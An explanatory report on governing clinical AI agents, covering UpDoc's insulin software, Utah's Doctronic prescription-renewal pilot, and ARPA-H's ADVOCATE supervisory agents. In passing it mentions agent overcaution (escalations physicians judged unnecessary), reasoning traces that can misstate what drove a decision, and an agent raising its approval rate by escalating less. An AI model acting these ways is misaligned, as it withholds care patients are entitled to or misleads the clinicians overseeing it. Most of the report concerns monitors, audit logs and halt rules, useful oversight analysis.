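The FDA (2025) cleared the insulin product on 23 December 2025 as prescription software for adults with type 2 diabetes. A clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the method for adjusting the dose. The patient types, chats or speaks to report glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken. The software then calculates the next dose from the clinician's plan. By default, it can change a dose by at most 20%, so the next dose for a patient on 30 units would be between 24 and 36 units.

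Rules cover only the cases that somebody foresaw, so if a patient reports a symptom that the plan does not list, the software locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. This will sometimes send people to a doctor unnecessarily, but it prevents the software from raising a dose while ignoring a new symptom.

Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) argues that when dosing rules are fixed, the greatest risk is that the language model passes them the wrong facts from a conversation. If a patient gives a glucose reading as "180, sorry, 130" and the model records 180, the rules will work correctly but calculate the dose from the wrong number. The product also accepts readings sent directly from a glucose meter, which avoids this error.

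The clearance is narrower than some descriptions of the product suggest. The FDA reviewed the product through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. UpDoc compared its product with d-Nav, an earlier insulin-dose calculator, and FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025) classifies UpDoc's product as a drug-dose calculator too. The company submitted software, cybersecurity and usability tests, but no clinical tests.

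The clearance includes a predetermined change control plan, which lets UpDoc add insulin products, languages and ways of entering data. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* requires every such change to keep the dosing logic deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose.

The December clearance covers only insulin instructions, but in Healthcare Innovation's *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?*, UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, describes a broader role for clinical AI, such as starting or stopping a medication and delivering a follow-up test. He also cites a randomised trial in which 81% of patients got their blood sugar under control, compared with about 25% under standard care. The trial lasted only two months, though, and tested an earlier research system, not UpDoc's product. Vakili says physicians still double-check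 the system in use.

In June 2026, UpDoc announced clearance for what it called the first medical software to use patient-facing large language models. The law firm McGuireWoods links the announcement to the December letter, while Innolitics thought it might refer to a newer clearance. The FDA's public documents describe a conversation service but do not identify a foundation model. They show that the agency accepted conversational data entry for a fixed calculation, not an agent that chooses treatment.

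The heart-failure system would give the model more freedom. It is part of a programme run by ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research. In UpDoc's design, the conversational model proposes an action, and rules built by clinicians check it against approved protocols before it is carried out. The programme's teams must submit their products to the FDA within 24 months of receiving their contracts.

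The rules in the insulin product produce the dose, while those in the planned system can only veto a proposal. They would stop a forbidden change but could let through a permitted one that a good cardiologist would not make. Rules and attestations solve different problems. A rule against raising spironolactone when potassium is above 5.0 is of little use if the model supplies the potassium figure, so a hospital would want clinicians to provide the rule and the laboratory to provide the figure.

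### Recording enough to reconstruct an action

An investigator can usually reproduce a static model's output from its stored input and version number. An agent may take different steps on a second run, so the record has to show the steps it took the first time.

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes recording an agent's objectives, permissions, configuration and policies before its first action. An activity journal then records tool use, intermediate outputs, contact with other systems, and any human intervention. A decision journal adds the context, sources, policy conditions and reasoning behind each action. The paper illustrates the idea with a customer-service email agent but does not evaluate it.

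Suppose that a patient goes into hospital with dangerously high potassium three weeks after the agent raised her spironolactone. A log entry that reads "50 mg, approved" will not tell the investigator much. To find out whether the laboratory, the model or the rule was at fault, the investigator needs:

- the patient's messages and the exact blood result the model received, with its date;
- the versions of the model, prompt and rules;
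- the agent's request, every attestation and the hub's decision;
- the pharmacy's confirmation and the message to the patient.

Salfeld-Nebgen wants the log to reveal tampering. One way is to include in each entry a hash, a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone edits an old entry, the hash in the next one no longer matches. Hashes don't reveal events that nobody logged. Someone who controls the whole log could also edit an entry and recalculate all the later hashes without being detected, unless an outside party has kept a copy of a recent hash.

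The FDA's summary of UpDoc says clinicians can see histories of insulin instructions, glucose readings, doses taken, meals, symptoms and changes to the plan, but it does not list the conversation. If the model recorded 180 when the patient meant 130, those histories would contain only the wrong number.

An agent's reasons are the hardest thing to record. Salfeld-Nebgen's log can show why the hub allowed an action, but not why the agent attempted it. Cheng and colleagues would store the reasoning the model writes as it works, but this text can omit or misstate what influenced the decision, so an investigator should treat it as fallible evidence. Rerunning the stored case many times with one fact changed, such as the patient's report of nearly fainting, may be more informative because it shows whether the decision changes. This is possible only if the supplier still offers the same version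 of the model.

### A simulated hospital with every control

Prakash and colleagues combine most of these controls in a proposal called Unified Agent Lifecycle Management. It has five layers.

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Identity and persona registry | Records each agent's owner, credentials and clinical scope |
| Orchestration and mediation | Resolves conflicts between agents |
| Context and memory | Limits the patient data each agent can retrieve and keep |
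| Guardrails and compliance | Checks actions against policy and can shut an agent down |
| Lifecycle and decommissioning | Manages changes, expiry, revocation of credentials and retention of logs |

The second layer handles conflicts between agents. For example, a discharge-planning agent may recommend sending a patient home while a medication-safety agent's warning about a drug is unresolved. Under the proposal, the discharge agent cannot override the safety agent until someone resolves the clinical risk.

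No hospital has tested the complete framework. Prakash and colleagues instead ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a model many times with random events. They simulated six months at three invented healthcare organisations, with 150, 400 and 800 beds, under four conditions: no governance, a register only, a generic risk-management approach based on NIST's AI framework, and the full proposal. They ran each combination 1,000 times. The random events included owners leaving, agents drifting from their approved scope, and prompt injections.

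For the medium-sized organisation, the full proposal cut the average time to revoke an agent's credentials from 15.5 days under the generic approach to 3.1 days, and raised the share of tool calls logged from 54.9% to 86.5%. Incidents per agent per month fell from 0.24 to 0.12. The paper reports this as a 56% reduction, but these figures give 50%.

These results largely follow from the assumptions, so they are not evidence that the proposal would work in a hospital. Prakash and colleagues assumed that the full proposal would detect 78–92% of problems and the generic approach 25–50%, before allowing for gradual adoption. They are open about this and describe the results as projections. They also report that all 105 statistical comparisons were significant, but this means little in a simulation, where adding runs can make almost any built-in difference significant.

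The simulation is more useful for showing where the proposal might fall short. To reach "managed", the second of the proposal's four maturity levels, an organisation must meet seven targets at once. Even with every layer in place, only 18–21% of runs reached that level within six months. The incident rate is a likely obstacle, because the medium-sized organisation's average of 0.12 is above the target of 0.10.

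The incident rate was also higher when the simulated organisation stopped improving partway, at 0.186 instead of 0.111. Prakash and colleagues say that a stall like this erases about 80% of the benefit, but their other figures suggest a smaller loss. If 0.111 is a 60% reduction, as they report, the rate without governance was about 0.28, and the stalled organisation kept more than half of the benefit.

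Central control creates a new point of failure. In simulated outages of the governance system, which assumed that agents kept working with weaker checks, incidents rose about 2.8-fold. The alternative is to stop every agent whenever the checks fail. That would be safe for the heart-failure agent's dose increases, provided that a patient with dangerous symptoms could still reach a nurse.

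## Human review, and when it can be reduced

Action checks miss problems that nobody foresaw, so a cautious deployer starts an agent under close human review. The deployer will also want to relax the review later, because an agent saves a doctor little time if the doctor has to review every action.

Unlike reading a static model's output, reviewing an agent's actions is a separate job that somebody has to schedule and pay for.

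| Form of review | When a person looks | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior review | Before each action | Stop an error before it reaches the patient | It takes the most time, and attention fades |
| Full retrospective review | After every action | Find errors, perhaps soon enough to correct them | The patient may already have taken the drug |
| Sampled review | After a share of actions | Estimate how often the agent errs | Most individual errors go unseen |
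| Escalation | When the agent, a patient or a pharmacist asks | Put hard cases in front of a person | It misses errors that nobody suspects |

Prior review prevents harm, whereas sampled review mostly measures how often the agent errs. A clinic that moves from prior to sampled review therefore relies on the agent, its action checks and its escalations to keep patients safe.

### What a reviewer needs

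Reviewing 200 renewals at two minutes each takes almost seven hours, so a doctor who has half an hour for them can do little more than sign.

The doctor also needs information that the agent did not select. A doctor who sees only the agent's summary can check whether the conclusion follows from it, but cannot tell that the summary leaves out the patient's cough. The patient's own messages, the latest blood results and the drug list should be on the same screen as the summary.

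Authority means that the doctor can refuse a renewal without asking anyone, and that nobody penalises the doctor for refusing often. Independence depends partly on money, because a doctor whose employer sells the agent has a reason to approve. It also depends on whether the doctor gives a second opinion by deciding before seeing the agent's recommendation, since a doctor who sees it first may simply go along with it.

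### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer with less checking than it needs. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases.

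Doctors given sound advice scored 85% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, and doctors given faulty advice on half the cases scored 73%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, and the loss on the cases with errors was probably about twice as large. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically, so training alone is not a reliable remedy. The trial was small and used written cases, but in some ways these were easier conditions than a clinic, where doctors also have a queue of patients.

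Review can work well when the process gives the reviewer a real decision to make. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at Google tested such a process in *Towards Physician-Centered Oversight of Conversational Diagnostic AI*. Their system interviews a patient by text but is not allowed to give individual medical advice. It then sends a summary with a proposed diagnosis and plan to a primary care doctor, who can change them and remains accountable for the decision.

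The researchers compared the system with nurse practitioners, physician assistants and doctors working under the same restriction, across 60 simulated scenarios. The system took better histories and wrote better summaries and plans, and the decisions after a doctor's review were also better. Reviewing its work took less time than a full consultation did in earlier research. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison probably understates what the clinicians could do, because clinicians do not normally have to withhold advice.

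In that study the doctor reviewed the case after the conversation but before the patient received any advice. The results therefore support letting a doctor review cases at a convenient time before patients receive advice, but not Utah's plan to allow prescriptions to be sent first and checked later.

### Utah's waiver and drug list

Utah has published a detailed plan for moving an agent from human review before it acts to review of a sample of its decisions. The agent belongs to Doctronic, a telehealth company, and renews prescriptions under the state's regulatory sandbox. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. All the parties signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. The service opened to patients in January 2026.

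Under the agreement, the state's licensing division will not treat the agent's renewals as unlicensed practice. It also will not discipline a clinician who is named as the prescriber on a renewal but relied on the agent and had no contact with the patient. A prescription can therefore carry the name of a clinician who never looked at it. The waiver does not change federal law or patients' right to sue, and either the office or the company can end the agreement at any time.

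A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The agent checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions, and asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and blood tests. If its guidelines support renewal, it can order another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply, and the pharmacist sees a label saying the order is AI-generated. The agent may not start a drug or change a dose. It must refer the case to a doctor if the information conflicts or the case is complex. The patient or pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

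The original list has 192 entries, from melatonin and vitamin E to apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause fatal bleeding. The state says it contains no controlled drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) adds that the list excludes injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is hard to reconcile with the inclusion of levothyroxine, metformin and spironolactone, because doctors ordinarily use blood tests to monitor patients on all three. The office has since removed flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache tablets.

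### Three phases and the first 250

The signed agreement sets out the phases as follows.

| Phase | Cases | Review by licensed physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

The agreement names benchmarks for each phase but sets no pass marks. In phase 1, the benchmarks are the share of requests the agent approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. Phase 2 adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor, and phase 3 adds patient satisfaction and speed. None of these directly measures harm, although the company must separately report any adverse outcome it learns of. The approval rate is also hard to interpret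 without a target, because an agent that approved every request would score 100%.

Under the first threshold, each medication group now advances separately after 250 prescriptions within that group, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office must also approve the move. The pilot was originally to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but the office changed the rule. Other accounts of the threshold differ. The agreement sets it at 250 patients overall, while Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each medication category.

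The new rule is much better, though its effect depends on how the office defines the groups. The agreement's drug list has nine classes. If each class is a group, physicians would review at least 2,250 renewals before the whole list could leave phase 1. But the class for drugs that prevent clots includes both aspirin and apixaban, so 250 renewals, mostly for aspirin, could release apixaban from prior review.

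Phase 2 is also less settled than it appears in the table. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in the second phase, whereas the agreement requires physicians to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients. Sampling would leave about 900 of those patients' cases unreviewed.

### The results published in May 2026

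In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The table applies these percentages to a hypothetical 1,000 requests.

| Outcome | Share | Out of 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Agent recommends renewal | 72% of requests | 720 |
| First physician agrees | 91% of recommendations | 655 |
| First or second physician agrees | 97% of recommendations | 698 |
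| Agent escalates | 28% of requests | 280 |
| Physician considers the escalation overcautious | 31% of escalations | 87 |

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give the number of cases, which affects how precise the agreement rate is. A rate of 91% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 84% to 95% if physicians had reviewed 100 recommendations, and 87% to 94% if they had reviewed 250.

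TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the other 9% of recommendations, the first physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second physician reviewed those cases and agreed with the agent in about two-thirds of them, which raised the agreement rate from 91% to 97%.

The 97% figure is biased in the agent's favor. A second physician reviewed only the cases where the first disagreed with the agent, and approval by either counted as agreement, so the second review could raise the rate but not lower it. A second physician might have questioned some of the 655 renewals that the first had approved. The 91% figure is a better estimate of how often one physician would approve the agent's recommendation.

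Both figures also depend on what the agent asked, because the physicians judged whether renewal was appropriate from the information it had gathered. If a patient had stopped taking the drug and the agent never asked about this, a physician who read the conversation might well agree with the renewal.

Some evidence suggests that the disagreements were mild. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in an update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic's risk ratings for the disagreements ranged from none to "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to misuse the agent found possible weaknesses, but the office thought these weaknesses were unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

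The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, also reports that reviewers agreed with the agent about as often as with each other. This comparison is fair because two doctors often disagree over whether a patient needs another blood test. The slides also say that an outside evaluation has begun, including a check of the data the company reports. That check is important because the company employs the reviewers, rates how serious their disagreements are, and benefits if review becomes lighter.

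However, the agent escalated about 87 patients in every 1,000 to a physician who thought they did not need one. TechTarget quotes the office as saying it is not "rushing" to reduce this overcaution. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic founder, told Fierce Healthcare the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Both positions are reasonable, but an agent tuned to approve more would differ somewhat from the one the physicians reviewed, and the extra approvals would come from cases it would previously have escalated as doubtful.

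### The medical board's demand

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the office on 20 April recommending that the state suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which a doctor adjusts doses and checks for side effects and new interactions. They also argued that patients who skip this step may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

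The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the directors of the Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the state's AI office replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician still approved every renewal. They noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed, that the board's role was advisory, and that it should have deliberated in a public meeting. They also offered to share the pilot's data and consult the board on future proposals.

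The reply is convincing about phase 1. If a licensed doctor really does review each renewal, stopping the pilot would mainly prevent the state from learning from it. But the board objected to renewal without a clinician's assessment, which is the purpose of the later phases, and the state's main reason for refusing to stop the pilot no longer applies once phase 2 begins. The American College of Physicians likewise objected to any plan for an AI system to approve renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time.

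The board's complaint about consultation also seems justified. Its chair, Alan Smith, said members were essentially told they had no say, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The July article describes the program's overseers as five AI specialists, none of them doctors. At the time, physicians were still reviewing every renewal, and the company expected to move to full automation soon. The office and the board have since set up a joint working group, which sees new proposals before the state approves them.

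### What the agent can see

Critics also objected that the agent does not have the patient's full health record. Surescripts can show that a pharmacy dispensed metformin in June, but not that a blood test in July found failing kidneys. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered three options:

- require Doctronic to obtain the patient's record, or have the patient speak to a doctor by video, before any renewal;
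- recommend one of these steps to each patient, and record the reason if the patient declines;
- change nothing.

The office chose the second. A strict requirement would shut out many people the pilot is meant to help, since about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The office also argued that other routes to a renewal rely on equally limited information. Telehealth doctors often renew drugs for patients they don't know, and Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own records. The comparison matters because missed medication also does harm, and the memorandum cites an estimate of 125,000 American deaths a year associated with not taking medicines as prescribed.

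The memorandum acknowledges that its comparison is weak. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine the patient. Past results also matter most in long-term drug treatment, which is what the pilot covers. Two of the office's reasons for a light requirement are weak as well. It is doubtful that the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory tests. The office also relies on a physician reviewing every renewal, but in phase 2 that review will no longer happen before the action.

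The office proposed firm requirements for a few drugs. Before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the agent would have to ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations, and refer the case to a physician if any answer was worrying. It would also need current laboratory results on file, and the patient would have to see a physician at about 90 days and then twice a year. Renewing chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would require a recent blood test. The memorandum proposes no such rule for spironolactone, although a high potassium level is at least as dangerous with that drug.

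This drug-by-drug approach is better than one rule for all 192 entries. A missing health record hardly matters for a nasal allergy spray, but for spironolactone it can mean that neither the agent nor a physician reviewing the same information sees the one number that should stop the renewal.

### How much 250 clean cases can establish

Suppose that physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious error. By the approximation used earlier for licensing, the true rate could still be as high as 3/250, or about 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. An agent that makes a serious error in 0.5% of renewals has a good chance of passing such a test:

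*P*(no serious error in 250) = 0.995²⁵⁰ ≈ 29%

At that rate, 20,000 renewals would contain about 100 serious errors. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients could use the service in its first year.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers recognise every serious error. If automation bias or missing records cause them to notice only 60%, 250 reviews count as only 150, and the upper bound rises to 3/150, or 2%. A clinic can estimate the share of errors they notice by adding invented cases with known errors to the reviewers' queue before any real prescription depends on the estimate.

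Reviewing 250 renewals in each of nine groups would give 2,250 reviews. If none contained a serious error, the upper bound on the serious-error rate would be 0.13% for the list as a whole, but only for the same mixture of drugs. The bound for any single group would still be 1.2%. To lower it to 0.1%, physicians would have to review 3,000 of that group's renewals without finding a serious error.

### What sampling misses

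Once the agent reaches phase 3, most of its errors will pass without any review. If reviewers check a random 10% of renewals and ten of all the renewals contain serious errors, the chance that none of the ten is in the sample is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

At the agreement's lower limit of 5%, the chance is 60%. There would have to be 29 serious errors for reviewers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one in a 10% sample, and 59 in a 5% sample. A reviewer who checks 10% of cases but recognises only half of the errors is no more likely to catch an error than one who checks 5% and recognises them all.

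Reviewers who check a random sample also spend most of their time on easy cases. Suppose 1,000 renewals contain ten serious errors, and five of those errors are among the 100 renewals for blood thinners. A random sample of 100 renewals will contain one error on average. If the reviewers instead check every blood-thinner renewal, they will see five. But they would know nothing about the other 900, so a sensible clinic would check all the risky renewals and a small random sample of the rest.

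The timing of review also matters. If renewals are reviewed monthly, a patient may have taken a full 30-day supply before anyone checks the renewal, although the review can still help later patients.

### Stricter terms for newer pilots

By October 2026, Utah had expanded the program by approving three more pilots that could eventually operate without a person reviewing each decision, Vaidya reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (2026). August AI will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic-floor exercise plans. Neither had begun by 8 October, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

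The third company, Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic because its system issues first prescriptions. It treats adults with non-severe acne and can choose only creams and other topical drugs from approved treatment plans. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, a physician reviews the prescriptions daily after the system issues them. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases.

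TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy who sits on Utah's advisory group, had warned of "scope creep", in which a company substantially changes a tool after adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. Nolla's pilot is not quite an example, since it has its own agreement and its drugs are fairly safe. But within a year of the first agreement, the state had moved from letting software renew a doctor's decision to letting it make the initial decision, and the state's slides for the medical board mention about 40 further proposals.

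At the same time, the state has tightened its conditions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now describes a general model for pilots that start new treatment, which is much more specific than the Doctronic agreement. In the table, a "hard stop" is a condition, such as pregnancy, that must block the agent or send the case to a person.

| Term | Doctronic agreement (2025) | General model for newer treatment pilots |
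|---|---|---|
| First reviewers | Licensed physicians | Two independent Utah-licensed physicians for each prescription |
| Pass mark | None stated | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |
| Number of cases | 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions per group | "Hundreds" |
| Final sample | 5–10% a month | At least 10% a month |
| Automatic return to full review | None stated | After a critical failure, data breach or severe adverse event |

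The terms of individual agreements do not always match this model. For example, ASCO AI in Oncology describes one reviewing physician for Nolla's first stage instead of the model's two. Doctronic's agreement ran only to October 2026, and the office had to decide whether to extend it.

### Writing a rule for less review

Doctronic's agent would fail the 95% pass mark on the first physician's agreement alone (91%) but pass it when a second opinion is included (97%). A rule should therefore define whose agreement counts before anyone sees the results.

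High agreement can hide a few dangerous errors, as it can with the models that grade test conversations, so the rule also needs a separate limit on the rate of serious errors, with a written definition of "serious". That limit should be set before the number of cases is chosen, because it determines how many are needed, roughly 3 divided by the tolerable rate if the reviewers find no serious errors. 250 cases should not be chosen first and the error rate they can rule out calculated afterwards.

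The rule also has to specify where review can be reduced. Permission should cover one version of the agent and a group of drugs with similar risks, and reviewers should have seen enough cases involving each important drug in the group. The reviewers should come from outside the company, or outsiders should at least recheck a random share of their approvals as well as their disagreements. Escalated cases need review too, because an agent can improve its approval rate by escalating less.

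Finally, the deployer needs to be able to return to prior review after a serious error. If it has sent its reviewing doctors to other work, a rule that restores review will leave patients waiting for their tablets. Some doctors must therefore stay available for as long as the agent runs, which reduces the savings a company can expect from automation.

For lisinopril, a clinic might require outside physicians to review 1,000 renewals by the current version of the agent, with the patients' kidney and potassium results in front of them. The agent would pass only if the physicians found no serious errors other than those planted to test them, and caught at least 90% of the planted ones. The clinic would then let the agent send renewals unattended, but physicians would check every renewal for a patient with kidney disease, and a random tenth of the others, within three days. After one serious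 error, the clinic would go back to reviewing every renewal before it is sent. Passing this test would still leave an upper bound of about 0.33% on the rate of serious errors, or one in 300 renewals. A clinic that considers that too high would need to review more cases before letting the agent send renewals unattended.

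## Monitoring after deployment and controlling changes

Once a clinic stops reviewing every renewal, it needs another way to detect when the agent gets worse. For a static model, the clinic can compare stored scores with patients' later diagnoses, as the Michigan researchers did with Epic's sepsis model. But an agent may start to ask patients fewer questions or escalate fewer cases while still answering dosing questions as accurately as ever, so the clinic also has to monitor what the agent does.

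Performance can change even if nobody alters the agent. Digital Health Insights lists new patient populations, data environments and model components among the causes of this drift. Lenz explains that FDA quality regulations call for a released device to be verified again when its design changes. This leaves a gap for changes outside the device. For example, if a laboratory starts reporting potassium in a different format, the heart-failure agent may misread the results even though its manufacturer has changed nothing.

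### What each method catches

Repeating the pre-release benchmark is the quickest way to detect a changed model. The cases stay the same, so if the agent passed 97% of them in March and 91% in April, the agent has changed. The method misses changes outside the agent. If the hospital begins to enrol dialysis patients and the benchmark contains none, the pass rate will stay at 97% even if those patients get poor care. According to Law (2025), the FDA noted in 2025 that static benchmarks are not designed to predict behaviour in changing clinical settings.

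Clinicians who read a sample of conversations can find errors that no test case anticipated, such as correct advice worded so badly that a patient takes a double dose. RAPS reports that the FDA's outside advisers suggested periodic review of chat transcripts. Sampling misses most rare errors, as the Utah arithmetic showed, and reviewers cannot see what is missing from the transcript. Expert review is also expensive and subjective, according to the FDA's summary of an advisory meeting.

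Drift detection compares the agent's current inputs and behaviour with its own past. Suppose the heart-failure agent carries out 500 reviews a week at one hospital and normally raises the dose in 20% of them, or 100. If nothing has changed, the weekly number will almost always fall between about 73 and 127 (three standard deviations either way), so 150 increases would call for an investigation. This method doesn't require anyone to judge individual cases, but it doesn't show whether a change is harmful, because a new guideline might also produce 150 increases.

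Totals can hide a problem in a small group of patients. If increases among 40 patients with severe kidney disease jump from 4 a week to 16, the hospital's total rises by only 12, to 112, and raises no alarm. Tracking that group separately would reveal the problem immediately. But a hospital that tracks 50 such measures every week should expect a false alarm about every seven weeks, and staff who keep investigating false alarms will stop checking carefully.

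Incident reports describe what happened to a particular patient, a detail that statistics lack. They miss any harm that nobody connects with the agent. For example, a patient who faints on a higher dose may blame the heat. Five hospitals may also each dismiss one odd event when all five together would look like a pattern, which is a good reason for the central error database the FDA's advisers proposed. The American Hospital Association wants the existing reporting system to capture failures specific to AI, such as unstable algorithms (24x7).

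Outcome measures, such as hospital admissions and deaths, can reveal harm that every other method missed, but they are slow, and one hospital rarely has enough patients to detect a change. If 20% of the 500 patients are admitted each year, the hospital should see about 25 admissions a quarter. A 25% rise would bring that to 31, which is well within ordinary variation. Across 20 similar hospitals, the same rise would take admissions from 500 to 625, which would be very hard to miss. Someone would still have to rule out other causes, such as a bad flu season.

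### When to restrict or halt

In 2025 the FDA asked for advice on what should trigger a reassessment and how to respond when performance falls, according to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*. The FDA has not set thresholds for agents. The triggers below are illustrations for the heart-failure agent.

| Signal | Immediate response | Condition for lifting it |
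|---|---|---|
| Dose increases leave their normal range | Repeat the benchmark and read 50 recent conversations | Staff find a harmless cause |
| The foundation model changes without notice | A nurse approves every dose change | The new version passes the benchmark |
| The agent overlooks a dangerous potassium result, but nobody is hurt | No more spironolactone increases | The manufacturer fixes and retests the fault |
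| A patient dies or goes into hospital, plausibly because of the agent's dose | Halt all dose changes | Outside clinicians review the case and similar ones |
| The agent exceeds its permissions, or its log stops | Halt the agent and revoke its credentials | Security staff find and close the gap |

A clinic should write these rules before launch, when nobody is yet under pressure to keep the service running. It also needs somebody on duty at night who can halt the agent without asking the manufacturer.

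Halting the agent does not cancel the instructions it has already given patients. A patient told on Friday to take a higher dose from Monday will do so unless someone calls. The clinic has to find such instructions in the log, cancel queued orders, and decide who will look after the patients. If a nurse needs ten minutes a week to review each patient, 500 patients take about 83 hours a week, which is more than two full-time nurses can cover. A clinic without spare nurses will be tempted to leave an agent running even when it has doubts about it.

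Permanent withdrawal takes more work. Each patient needs a named clinician, and the hospital must keep the logs for any later investigation.

### ADVOCATE

People cannot watch every action of an agent that works around the clock, so the FDA has asked whether supervisory agents could do part of the monitoring. ADVOCATE, the ARPA-H programme that includes UpDoc's planned heart-failure system, will test this idea. The programme aims to produce the first FDA-authorised clinical agent for cardiovascular care. It is due to run for four years and cost $62.7 million, of which ARPA-H has committed as much as $33.7 million for year one.

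| Technical area | Teams | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Patient-facing agent | Atman Health, Tempus AI, UpDoc | Support heart-failure patients between visits and escalate to clinicians |
| Supervisory agent | Stanford University | Monitor the clinical agents and detect unsafe recommendations |
| Use in health systems | Duke University, Kaiser Permanente | Test the agents in hospitals and clinics, including rural ones |

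The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the results independently. UpDoc and the other patient-facing teams must submit to the FDA within 24 months. ARPA-H's call for proposals, *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), schedules the large randomised studies for the following 15 months, so the first submissions may reach the FDA before anyone knows whether patients do better.

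Under the call, the supervisory agent reads the patient's messages and the clinical agent's outputs. It assesses the urgency of the case, the risks of acting and not acting, and the uncertainty in the clinical agent's reasoning, then lets the action proceed or sends it to a clinician. If the clinical agent's reasoning deteriorates, the supervisor must trigger a hard stop and switch the agent to a safe mode. Unlike the action check described earlier, which applies fixed rules to one request, the supervisor must also judge whether a permitted action is wise.

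ARPA-H wants this to replace having a clinician approve every output. According to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*, the American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, said autonomous cardiovascular care "without clear physician oversight raises serious concerns about patient safety". Stanford's researchers describe their goal more modestly, as an assistive tool that frees physicians for harder decisions.

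The call sets two targets for the end of the second year: the supervisor should judge the clinical agent's accuracy correctly more than 95% of the time, and the clinical agent should make serious errors less than 3% of the time. If both only just reached their targets, and the supervisor was equally accurate on good and bad actions, 300 of every 10,000 proposed actions would contain serious errors. The supervisor would stop 285 of them and let 15 through. It would also stop 485 sound actions, so clinicians would find nothing wrong in 63% of the cases it sent them. These targets are a reasonable start for a research programme, but they are too loose for unattended care of many thousands of patients.

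### Stanford's three stages

Stanford's system is called STEWARD, and ARPA-H is funding it with $14.9 million. Vuong (2026), in *Project seeks to create oversight for AI use in healthcare*, describes what each stage checks:

1. **Outlier filtering** compares the patient's information and the agent's recommendation with clinical trial data. Where no trial data exist, it uses past decisions and guidelines.
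2. **Rule-based screening** verifies the facts behind the recommendation, including medical history, dose and drug interactions.
3. **An auditing agent** examines the clinical agent's reasoning and treatment decision in depth. It also provides feedback meant to make the clinical agent more accurate.

Each stage costs more to run than the one before, so the system can use the cheap checks for ordinary cases and save the expensive one for doubtful cases. Suppose the first two stages cost 0.01 and 0.1 cents per decision and the audit costs 50 cents. Auditing all of 100,000 decisions would cost $50,000. If the first two stages ran on every decision and passed only 2% to the auditor, the whole process would cost about $1,110.

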